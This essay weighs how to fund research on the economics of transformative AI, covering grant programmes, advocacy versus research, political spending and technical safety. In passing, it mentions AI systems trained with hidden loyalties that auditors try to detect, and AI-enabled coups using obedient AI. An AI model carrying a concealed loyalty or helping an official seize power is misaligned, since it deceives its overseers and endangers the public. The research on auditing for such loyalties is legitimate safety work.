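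In their introduction to the 2025 Stanford conference papers, Agrawal and colleagues argue that laws and institutions change slowly while AI improves quickly, so the research has to come before the need for it is obvious. Brynjolfsson told them that economists needed to "radically increase" their attention to AI. In one chapter, Manning and Aguirre identify 7.2 million American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. A government could sensibly start a retraining programme with these workers, though a different measure of exposure might well identify different people.

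Noah Smith, an economics writer who also declined to sign the July statement, argues in his newsletter Noahpinion against the plan to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He thinks nobody can know a technology's effects this early. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, expected radiologists to disappear within a few years, but hospitals hired more of them. Employment rates for Americans in their early twenties are about the same as before ChatGPT, so Smith thinks doing nothing may be the right economic policy. But if he is right that such effects are unpredictable, a lot of research that tries to predict them is also a waste of money.

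Much of the research funders have in mind doesn't depend on prediction, though. Anthropic suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected retraining programmes to see whether they still work at scale. The results would be useful if AI displaced millions of people in 2028, but also in an ordinary recession. Smith's case for doing nothing also needs evidence, and the evidence is disputed. Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which follows 4.6 million workers, shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. Windfall Trust notes that Jason Furman, a former White House economist, judged AI's total effect on jobs so far to be "small to zero".

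Another objection is that the work would be easier later, because people will know more about AI in a few years and AI tools may by then do some of the hardest reasoning. 80,000 Hours considers this objection to macrostrategy research in particular, and replies that nobody knows which risks will become urgent first and that it would be unwise to count on automating this research soon.

Delaying funding makes more sense for theory than for field trials. If an AI system can write an excellent model of taxation in an afternoon in 2029, a foundation might get better value by keeping its money until then. But a three-year trial of income support that starts in 2027 will end in 2030 however capable AI becomes, because researchers have to see what happens to the families over those three years. Deciding now which trials are worth running also requires some theory.

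### What the 2026 pledges leave out

Before 2026, it was easy to argue that few people worked on these questions. Becker describes METR as in triage, with some of the most basic questions unanswered, and thinks much of its work falls "embarrassingly short" of what the subject needs. He considers the field so shallow that a newcomer from economics could quickly do work at its frontier. He suggests randomised trials of AI on real technical work, repeated surveys of how much it speeds up technical workers, and contests in which experts judge people and AI systems on open-ended tasks. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, made a similar list after a conference that October, starting with more forecasts of economic effects and better theories and measures of what AI can do.

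Even specialists have not always considered the main question, which is what the world would be like if computers could do everything that people can. In the draft *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself that question.

Funders have since filled some of these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides the kind of forecasts Cunningham wanted. Data on AI trends is also no longer short of money. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025. If Epoch's 20 staff cost about $4 million a year, the new grant alone would cover them for more than five years, so Epoch can presumably expand considerably.

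Research on helping displaced workers is also much better funded than before, at least on paper. Anthropic's fund has five priorities: how firms bring AI into the workplace, how people move between jobs, income support, workers' ownership of AI's gains, and public investment. The fund should help most with three of the nine Grand Challenges that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set: income distribution, well-being and the transition to a new economy. It offers much less to researchers studying decision-making power, relations between countries, the flow of information or AI safety. Anthropic welcomes proposals on other topics, but its money is mostly for trials, and some questions, such as who should control the most powerful AI companies, can't be studied that way.

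*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide, lists several neglected questions. One is how AI will affect low-income countries, which have often grown by using plentiful, cheap labour and could lose that route if AI can replace workers. Another is whether a few AI companies with great market power would also gain political power. The guide also suggests that models of outright catastrophe may get too little attention because economists like to study trade-offs, which makes such papers hard to publish. These are informed impressions, not findings from a systematic literature review. But Anthropic concedes that its own funding directions are "somewhat US-centric", which is consistent with the guide's point about low-income countries.

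The AI safety funders have more money too, but they look for different things. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a grantmaking platform's guide to these funders, describes Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new organisations. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An economist who needs $300,000 to study AI and growth in Africa would therefore probably fall outside Project Tailwind's scope and below the $1 million minimum of Anthropic's fund.

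Some governance questions have funders. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI governance in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures makes grants on the concentration of power, according to 80,000 Hours. Research on retraining and AI trends is probably no longer neglected, but research on poor countries and cheap theoretical work could still be.

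### What more money could buy

Forethought is the clearest example of an institute that could use more money. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $3.9 million while it was hiring, because its applicants were strong and it thought it might not be able to afford everyone it wanted. It planned to study AI-enabled coups, deals with AI systems and how to govern space, among other topics. It published two budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time equivalents and one of $5.1 million for about 16.

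The extra million would therefore pay for three more people, at a little over $320,000 each including overheads and activities such as fellowships and events. That is well above the $150,000 to $250,000 per person used earlier to estimate the field's spending on staff. If Forethought's costs are typical, the field's money pays for fewer researchers than that estimate implies.

Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving both evaluated Forethought, endorsed it and recommended it to other donors. Coefficient's approval would normally help a great deal, but Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, considered Forethought a poor fit for its preferences at the time. Forethought said that it couldn't speak to the reasons. When a field has so few large donors, one couple's preferences can leave an institute short of money even if hundreds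 of millions of dollars are available.

Organisations raising money nearly always say they could spend more. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research group that works mostly on global health and animal welfare but also on AI, had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and said it could use at least $9.3 million productively. Forethought's claim is more convincing because two outside evaluators endorsed the organisation as a whole, but their endorsement doesn't show that its next three hires would do work as good as its first thirteen staff.

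It is hard to tell from the job market whether money or talent is scarcer. 80,000 Hours warns would-be macrostrategy researchers that jobs are few and employers are very selective. This could be because institutes lack the money to hire all the excellent applicants, or because they have the money but few applicants are good enough. Forethought's hiring round suggests that it was short of money rather than good applicants, but that is only one institute in one year.

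AI companies make the shortage of talent worse. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at those companies. He was considering higher pay and expected to help other organisations pay more too. Higher salaries might keep a good researcher at a nonprofit, but some of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway, so 20% more funding could produce much less than 20% more research.

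Funders also need staff to find, check and follow up projects. Coefficient is short of such staff, and Berger explained that many of its best grants weren't possible until it had recruited someone to found the organisation. Those grants were far above Coefficient's minimum standard. Coefficient may have opened Project Tailwind because a larger budget does little when the institutes it would fund don't exist yet.

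Anthropic's problem with small grants comes from the same shortage. To spend $200 million in awards of $50,000, the old maximum under its Economic Futures Program, the company would have to make 4,000 grants. At $20 million each, it would have to make only ten, which even a small team could follow closely. Choosing large grants is sensible for Anthropic, but it leaves other funders to make the small ones.

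Other funders have found ways to delegate grantmaking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants quickly. Lightcone Commons, the new grantmaker, has part-time evaluators and charges a standard fee of 5%, or about $2.25 million on the $45 million it expects to distribute in its first round. If it chooses grants well, a shortage of grantmaking time is a poor reason for donors to hold back, because they can buy more of it for a 5% fee.

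It is too early to say how well it chooses, and speed can cause trouble. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, but its evaluators recommended about $63 million, mostly for work on AI risk of all kinds. The head of the company that runs the process admitted to confusion and delays, and said that some applications the evaluators liked had not advanced. Berger also doubts that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's saves much.

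The best evidence on whether good researchers would change what they work on to get funding comes from medicine. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to what the agency had asked for. Both effects faded after four or five years.

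Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, using data on which competitions they entered, how much money each offered and how far its topic was from their earlier work. A scientist had to expect about $4 million in grants to change direction by 30%, a size of change that is common in his data. At that rate, Anthropic's entire fund would shift 50 people by 30%. Researchers "like to stay in their lane", as a summary by the American Economic Association puts it, and they respond much more to calls that resemble their existing work.

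The comparison is probably too pessimistic for economists. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, techniques and staff, while a theorist who moves from banking crises to AI mostly needs time to read. Korinek made that switch in 2015, when there was little money in it. The $4 million also pays for research, not only for persuading people to change topic. In the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants might be more than offset because they attracted more productive scientists. A generous call for work on transformative AI could similarly attract strong economists who would otherwise have ignored it.

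Major science funders almost never pay researchers just to change focus, because they nearly always want papers in return, which Myers found surprising. A year free of teaching might be enough for a tax economist to learn how AI systems work and what people expect them to do, and would cost a small fraction of $4 million. Graduate students would cost even less, because they have less earlier work to leave behind. But if economists return to their old subjects as quickly as the medical researchers did, a single round of grants in 2027 would keep them working on AI only until about 2032, roughly halfway through the ten years that Cunningham is worried about.

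## The case for spending on advocacy or technical safety instead

A donor who expects AI to transform the economy could pay people to persuade legislators, or engineers to make AI systems safe, instead of funding research on that transformation. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made a detailed case for advocacy in spring 2025. He was mostly worried about companies releasing dangerous systems, but his argument applies to any research meant to change policy, including economics.

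Green-Lowe treats the value of policy work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the people promoting them. On this view, even good ideas have almost no value if nobody promotes them. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks there should be more advocates than researchers.

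### How Green-Lowe counted

He went through the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, and looked up some people on LinkedIn. He counted anyone with a title like "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone with a title like "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did, and counted some people as half-time. He made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He didn't publish the list, but offered to show it to anyone with a good reason to see it.

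He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical researchers, and people who think companies should make all the decisions about AI themselves. Some of his other exclusions affect the ratio of researchers to advocates more. Counting Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers raises it to 4.0. Also adding the 64 researchers at GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk brings it to 5.2. They were mostly in Britain but often worked on questions that matter to American policy. Counting his own ten staff as advocates would lower the original ratio to 3.1, though some of them wrote policy papers.

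The worldwide headcount from September 2025, used earlier to estimate spending, includes 284 people who are probably researchers and 79 at advocacy groups, which is also a ratio of 3.6 to one. The exact match is a coincidence, because the two counts cover different countries and sort people differently, but a ratio of between three and five to one seems about right for 2025.

Green-Lowe excluded his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down that year. It had about $150,000 left, with costs of $133,000 a month, and closed later in 2025. The group's need for money gave him an obvious motive to argue that funders undervalued advocacy. That motive doesn't discredit his count, but it is a reason to check his explanation of why the money stopped.

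A former colleague of his has since blamed the group's own mistakes as well, such as hiring too quickly and lacking a clear direction. The group held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, none of which passed. The colleague said "we don't really know" when asked whether this work had made a difference.

American tax law also explains some of the imbalance. Donors can't deduct gifts to nonprofits that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't give to them at all. So a funder who fully agrees with Green-Lowe might still find it easier to pay for a report.

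### A small model of the argument

Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people were on the site, it would be silly for one of them to spend all year surveying.

Suppose that an advocate working alone does one unit of useful persuasion a year, and that researchers make every advocate more productive, but by less and less. One researcher raises each advocate's output by 20%, four raise it by 40%, and a hundred raise it by 200%. With A advocates and R researchers, the total is

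A × (1 + 0.2√R)

With Green-Lowe's numbers, the total is about 214 units. Another researcher would add only 0.4 units, because only 56 advocates could use the work. Another advocate would add 3.8, because they could use everything the 200 researchers had already produced. If a funder could reassign all 258 people, the best split would be about 198 advocates and 60 researchers, for a total of 505 units, more than twice the current total.

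The best ratio of advocates to researchers also depends on the size of the field, falling from nine to one in a team of ten to a little over two to one in a field of 5,000. A large field can support a larger share of researchers because more people benefit from each one.

The 20% is invented, but even if research were ten times as useful to each advocate, the best number of researchers would rise only from 60 to 83. The number of people who use the research matters much more. If about 560 people used it instead of 56, another researcher would add 3.9 units, about the same as another advocate, and there would be no reason to move anyone between research and advocacy.

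It could easily be that large for economics. Green-Lowe counted only people who describe themselves as working on AI governance. A trade union lobbying for longer unemployment benefits, a Treasury official or a journalist can all use a paper on AI and retraining, but none of them would appear in his count. Papers on how AI might escape human control probably have fewer such readers, so his argument is stronger for those papers.

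The ratio also doesn't show that researchers would be good advocates. Green-Lowe himself thinks the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people seldom choose jobs that involve hours of reading alone. He would still accept weaker advocates while they learned, because he thinks one more advocate is worth far more than one more researcher. In the model, adding an advocate who is a quarter as effective as the others still contributes more than twice as much as adding a researcher.

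### Can research work without advocates?

Green-Lowe ranks work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators who pass a law change those incentives directly. People who persuade legislators are one step away, people who draft bills are two, and people who comment on other people's proposals are three. Theories and forecasts are at least four steps away. His examples include the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. Most research on the economics of transformative AI would also fall in this last group.

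This argument seems too harsh. A finance ministry needs a growth forecast to plan its budget, and its officials can look one up without anybody lobbying them. Funders have also paid for research that goes straight to the people who use it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to two Washington research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, to train and advise governments and companies.

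But research isn't automatically put to direct use either. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety work and an actual plan for funding it. He wanted to hire researchers who could turn outside work on the big questions into a grantmaking strategy. Even Coefficient, about as sympathetic a reader as such a paper could have, needs someone to do this work. That person would be an analyst, though, and Green-Lowe would count them on the research side.

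The American vice president read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that most of the work behind the scenario was research, and that the research was what made people trust it. Green-Lowe replied that it was an advocacy document, with a vivid story up front and the research on separate pages for anyone who wanted to check it. Another reader thought its success was easy to exaggerate, since a politician can read something without changing any decision, and suggested that its lead author spend more time meeting the few hundred people who matter most. All three could be right, because the research made the story credible and the story got it read, but someone still had to ask for a particular law.

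Green-Lowe's best evidence comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These people needed to be told things that specialists already knew, so more research wouldn't have helped them. Experiments on lobbying and on informing officials can partly show whether telling them changes how they act.

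Advocates need proposals that survive scrutiny, but Green-Lowe thinks the research for basic safety rules is finished, because almost any requirement that a company get a second opinion before releasing a very powerful model would be better than none. He estimated that his group's own proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even if each life is valued at only $1 million.

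That calculation doesn't apply to economic policy, where basic questions about taxes and retraining are still open. An advocate who asks a senator to support a tax on AI's returns will face some of these questions in the first meeting. "Do something" is reasonable advice when the choice is between a safety audit and no audit, but not when it is between two taxes, one of which might fall mostly on workers.

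Critics of early advocacy also worry that it could lock in bad policy. Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year term on average, so a badly designed rule can last for decades. Green-Lowe's group wrote a model bill with thresholds based on the computing power used to train an AI system, which could become meaningless if companies start to build these systems differently. Green-Lowe answered that the bill would create an office to update the thresholds. Congress could also make such a law expire unless renewed.

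A failed bill can do damage too. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Opponents called the fears behind it alarmist fantasies. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, worried that if even California wouldn't enact such a modest law, legislators elsewhere might conclude that the case for it was weak.

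Green-Lowe thinks a bill would have met opposition whenever it was introduced, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and at least one would have noticed. A critic pointed out that many of those lobbyists work on unrelated issues, and that in 2024 several from one firm represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group. This makes 299 a weaker measure of the industry's strength, though Green-Lowe used it only to show that nobody could pass such a law quietly. He is probably right that waiting doesn't avoid opposition, but it can still help if advocates use the time to fix weaknesses that opponents would otherwise find.

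### What the 2026 campaigns paid for

Green-Lowe wrote when AI advocacy had very little money. His former colleague guessed that it received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, on top of the $20 million it gave in February. Together, the two gifts are twice the colleague's estimate of annual funding for all AI advocacy. Green-Lowe's group cost about $160,000 a year per employee. At that rate, $40 million would fund 250 advocates for a year, more than four times as many as he had counted in the whole country.

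Public First Action won't spend all the money that way, because it also pays for campaigns to change public opinion. These include a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The group also had other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that the group had received $20 million in the previous ten days, before Anthropic's second gift.

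Much of the new political money comes from people who want lighter regulation. Leading the Future, a rival network, raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Both networks run super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. That is not far below the best guess of $100 million for spending on all non-technical research in 2025.

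Anthropic's money shouldn't be part of the $79 million, because the company gave it on condition that it wouldn't be used to influence elections. The condition matters for Green-Lowe's argument because he wanted people who would explain AI to congressional staff and ask for specific laws, whereas super PACs mostly buy advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Two of the advertisements had lines that would teach a voter nothing about AI: one praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

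Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent on the race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent against him and Public First spent for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who, as Stan notes, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race shows a limit of the simple model above, which leaves out opponents. When each side's spending provokes the other to spend more, an extra dollar of advocacy can achieve very little.

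The networks were more cautious in the general election. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But such spending can also be judged by its effect on legislation. The cryptocurrency industry, which knew exactly which bills it wanted, used the same approach in 2024, and CNBC credits it with helping to pass a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money.

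The fight over the RAISE Act was also about details. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future then supported the law but still spent about $8 million against Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version. Someone had to work out what companies should report and how large a fine would change their behaviour. More campaign money makes this research more useful, because more people are now ready to fight over the answers.

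It does less for economists, because the main dispute between the networks is over whether a federal law should override state laws on AI, and neither is known for campaigning on taxes or income support. However, their spending is a subject for governance research. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and warns about the concentration of influence. Economists had neglected the question of whether rich AI companies will also gain political power, and the 2026 campaigns provide some of the first good data on it.

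### Making the systems safe first

One argument for funding technical safety is that a well-designed tax on AI profits won't matter much if people lose control of very capable AI systems. Technical researchers also have an easier route to the people who use their work. One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that AI companies would adopt a good safety technique on their own, because shareholders gain nothing from a product that kills them. The reader thought this was a better bet than trying to outspend the industry on lobbying. Green-Lowe agreed that companies would quickly adopt most good technical ideas, and said he objected only to governance research.

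Technical work can also use more money than it could a few years ago. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving found that better AI models had made safety ideas easier to test by experiment, and that the main constraint was now funding and talent rather than a lack of promising research directions. It invited proposals, simplified its approval process and more than tripled its technical grants in a year. People also want to do the work. The MATS training programme accepts only 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security.

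However, a technically safe system does what its operators intend, and they may intend to keep the profits or seize power. An obedient AI army would make a coup easier because human soldiers can refuse orders. Workers replaced by AI would lose their wages even if the AI never misbehaved. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected rapid AI progress to concentrate wealth.

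An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people keep control of AI and, if they do, a 50% chance that its benefits are widely shared. Suppose also that a future with control and sharing is worth 100, one with control but extreme concentration is worth 60, and one without control is worth nothing. Raising the chance of control by one percentage point then adds 0.8 to the expected value, while raising the chance of sharing by one point adds 0.36. On these numbers, technical work is the better investment unless a point of control costs more than about twice as much as a point of sharing.

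Suppose that the concentrated future is a permanent dictatorship and worth only 20. A point of control then adds 0.6 and a point of sharing adds 0.72, so work on power and income is slightly better. People who fear a dictatorship run with obedient AI should therefore find the technical case much weaker than people whose worst expectation is a very unequal democracy. Nobody knows what a point costs in either field, but Coefficient alone spent more on technical safety in 2025 than the best guess for spending on all non-technical research, so funders may already have bought the cheapest technical gains.

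Companies might also decline to use an expensive safety technique. Green-Lowe's own account of their incentives suggests this, because executives collect most of the profit from an early release and bear only a small part of any harm to the public. Companies will probably adopt a technique voluntarily if it costs them nothing, but it may take a law to make them adopt one that delays a product by six months. When Anthropic announced its second donation, it argued that people need protection from AI's risks before they can enjoy its benefits, and it called for governments to have the power to check companies' safety claims and to slow or block dangerous models. Technical researchers can develop the tests, but who should have the power to block a model is a question for governance research.

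## Disagreement over which questions to fund

People who agree that this research deserves more money disagree about what to study. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation want large tests of policies that a government could adopt. Forethought and Joel Becker, who used to work on evaluation methods at METR, would rather economists studied AI far more capable than today's. Others doubt that economists should lead the work.

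### Large trials of policy

Anthropic argues for trials because there is too little evidence on which policies would work in an economy transformed by AI. It acknowledged this in June 2026, in a framework of policies for several economic scenarios. A month later it published a research agenda that invites outside researchers to find out which of those policies would work.

Its five priorities would lead to different experiments. To study AI in the workplace, a company could introduce it in some teams under a plan that workers helped to write, and in others under management's plan. Researchers would assign teams at random and see who gained. To help people move between jobs, they could test apprenticeships in occupations where AI has taken over the junior tasks. For income support, they might test basic help for people who have used up their unemployment benefits or never qualified for them.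 To give workers a stake in AI's gains, a town with a large data centre could pay its residents a regular dividend. For public investment, Anthropic suggests guaranteed jobs in the spirit of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young Americans on conservation projects in the 1930s.

Anthropic's grants are usually $5 million to $30 million, with a minimum of $1 million, because experiments like these are expensive. It may pay more for an especially promising project, and would also consider a partner that could expand a programme of small pilots. It wants researchers to publish what they learn at key milestones, because early evidence can be more useful than a complete answer that comes too late. In 2025, it gave much smaller grants and wanted findings within six months.

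The "fire drill" for job programmes, in which a state would expand a course very quickly, is an example of a large trial that could reveal problems a small one would miss. Suppose a course retrains 200 laid-off clerks as medical technicians, and 60% of them find jobs in their new field. If the state has 2,000 such vacancies a year, it can easily absorb 120 more technicians. But if it trains 20,000 clerks, at most one in ten can get one of those jobs, however good the course is. The state might also run out of teachers. Ideally, the expansion would start in counties chosen at random, and researchers would see which of these problems appeared first.

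A drill in ordinary times would test whether the state can train people quickly, but not whether they could find jobs in a real emergency, because most employers would be hiring as usual. In a real emergency, AI might be eliminating vacancies at the same time, including those for medical technicians.

The OpenAI Foundation has similar preferences. Siddarth and Zaremba promise to fund pilots "at a meaningful scale" and argue against waiting for certainty about the pace of change.

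Schmidt Sciences' *AI at Work* programme also favours field experiments, but much smaller ones. Schmidt Sciences set it up because there are too few good studies of what happens when workplaces adopt AI. In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) announced awards to 19 studies. One tests AI support for unemployed young people in South Africa, and another looks at language models that people in Sierra Leone use by text message. The programme's priorities for its 2026 round are how displaced workers adjust and how AI affects scientists' productivity. It supports early-career economists, including graduate students, who would struggle to run a $5 million trial.

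### AI far beyond today's

Becker thinks studying "yesterday's AI" is not among the most important things an economist could do. His first question is how long it will be before AI can greatly speed up AI research. His second is whether, and how soon, that would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His third is what governments should do, given the answers. Questions about jobs and adoption matter to him mainly if they affect how much productive capacity AI companies could soon control.

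A simple model shows why the speed of progress after automation matters so much for policy. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

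2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is 2, each takes about 30% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes a year in all three cases, then after three years the software is four times as efficient when r is one half, eight times when r is 1, and nearly 70 times when r is 2. In the last case, the model predicts infinite efficiency after about three years and five months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as the computing power needed for experiments, would have to slow progress. Still, a legislature that takes two years to pass a tax law could probably cope with the slowest case but not the fastest.

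Economists already estimate numbers like r for other industries by comparing research effort with the improvements that followed. Becker wants them to build growth models, work out how to interpret measures of faster AI research, and decide which data from AI companies would be most informative. He also wants trials of AI on difficult technical work, which is close to Schmidt Sciences' new priority on scientific productivity. A trial of how much AI speeds up chemists could therefore interest both, whereas a trial of AI in shops would probably interest only Schmidt Sciences.

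Forethought is more interested in power and institutions. According to its *Donate* page, most work so far has tried to prevent misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people didn't intend. Much less attention has gone to other problems, such as how to govern an automated army, control new weapons of mass destruction and avoid a dictatorship. One staff member works on ways to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, because a system that seemed to serve a government but really obeyed one official could help that official stage a coup. Forethought also studies how to reach a future that is close to the best possible, which it thinks might matter even more than avoiding catastrophe.

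Researchers could train a model to have a hidden loyalty and test whether auditors find it, but they can't run a randomised trial of coups. Much of the research on AI-enabled coups therefore has to rest on history and argument, which makes its mistakes hard to discover. Forethought replies that early work on AI risk, by people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was also speculative, yet got some important things right and led to much of today's safety research. This is some evidence that speculative work can be useful, but people tend to remember the speculation that turned out well.

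The 2025 Stanford conference was meant to get economists to think about far more capable AI. In one of its papers, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If the computing power to replace an accountant costs $20,000 a year, no employer will pay her more than that. As computing power grows, workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

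According to Tom Cunningham, however, about half of the conference papers dealt with existing AI. The summaries by Agrawal and colleagues make this plausible. Coyle and Poquiz wrote about what GDP statistics miss, such as free digital goods, and Ludwig and colleagues wrote about algorithms that help people make choices they would agree with on reflection. Neither subject requires AI as capable as the best human minds. Some papers could fit either group, such as Athey and Morton's, which argues that AI's high fixed costs favour a few large suppliers. That could be true of both today's systems and much stronger ones.

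Economists have professional reasons to focus on the present. One economist working on transformative AI complains that reviewers hate unfamiliar models and journal editors avoid risks, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Many economists also doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. If they are right, studies of existing AI will stay useful for longer than Becker expects.

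### Doubts about economists

Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety, considers the new field of transformative AI economics overrated. He accepts that economics has some useful ideas, but he thinks it inclines people to expect a fairly normal future and that economists have a poor record on advanced AI. He would rather fund projects in which economics is only one of several disciplines. He also thinks the field comes too late, because building a field takes years, and he would have been more enthusiastic if the work had started five years earlier.

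The timing argument works well against new doctoral programmes, since a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2032 or later. It is weaker against paying established economists to change subject. Leong's alternative might not be much faster, because lawyers, economists and computer scientists who have never worked together also need time to understand one another.

Economists can change their minds, as Daron Acemoglu has. He is known for low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and Lichtenberg reports that he finds much of the talk about it "brainless". But he now says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, and he signed the July 2026 statement. Leong could fairly answer that many people outside economics were worried years earlier.

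In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit argues that most economic models of the world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading because economists usually adjust a few numbers and leave the structure of society unchanged. For example, a model might show everyone living comfortably on dividends because it assumes that courts will still protect people's shares. That assumption could fail if a few people control an automated army, but the model's equations would not reflect this.

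Some of the Stanford papers question the structure. Hadfield and Koh argue that contract law and market oversight need redesigning for an economy in which AI agents trade with one another. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model how AI could pass on information so well that people have little reason to produce it, which would eventually leave AI with less to pass on. Kulveit's criticism applies better to papers that predict who will earn what while assuming that property rights survive.

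Economists had asked for help from other disciplines before Leong's criticism. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), the early draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, emphasises collaboration across disciplines. The nine Grand Challenges in the finished agenda include decision-making power and safety risks, which political scientists and engineers know more about than most economists do. But Leong's objection is partly about who leads, and three economists chose the challenges.

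The *Open Call for Proposals* from Humanity AI, the programme of ten American foundations, asks for projects in which the communities most affected by AI are "setting the agenda, not just informing it". For example, teachers might hold an assembly to write rules for AI in schools, or workers might challenge the use of AI to monitor them. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, and projects that consist mainly of research don't qualify.

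A laid-off clerk probably knows better than an economist why people drop out of a retraining course. But she has no more experience than anyone else of an economy in which AI does most of the work, so Humanity AI's argument is stronger for policies that deal with the next few years. Anthropic has suggested comparing AI plans written with workers to plans written by managers, which would test part of that argument. The results could show whether plans written with workers lead to higher pay or output, but not whether workers deserve a say even if output is lower.

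### A three-year trial of income support

Suppose a funder pays for a trial that begins in 2027. Researchers recruit office workers who have lost their jobs and randomly choose some of them to receive $2,000 a month for three years, or $72,000 each. A $30 million grant, with $3 million set aside for the research, would pay for 375 recipients. If the comparison group has 750 people and about half of them find work, the trial would reliably detect a change of nine percentage points in employment but could easily miss a change of four.

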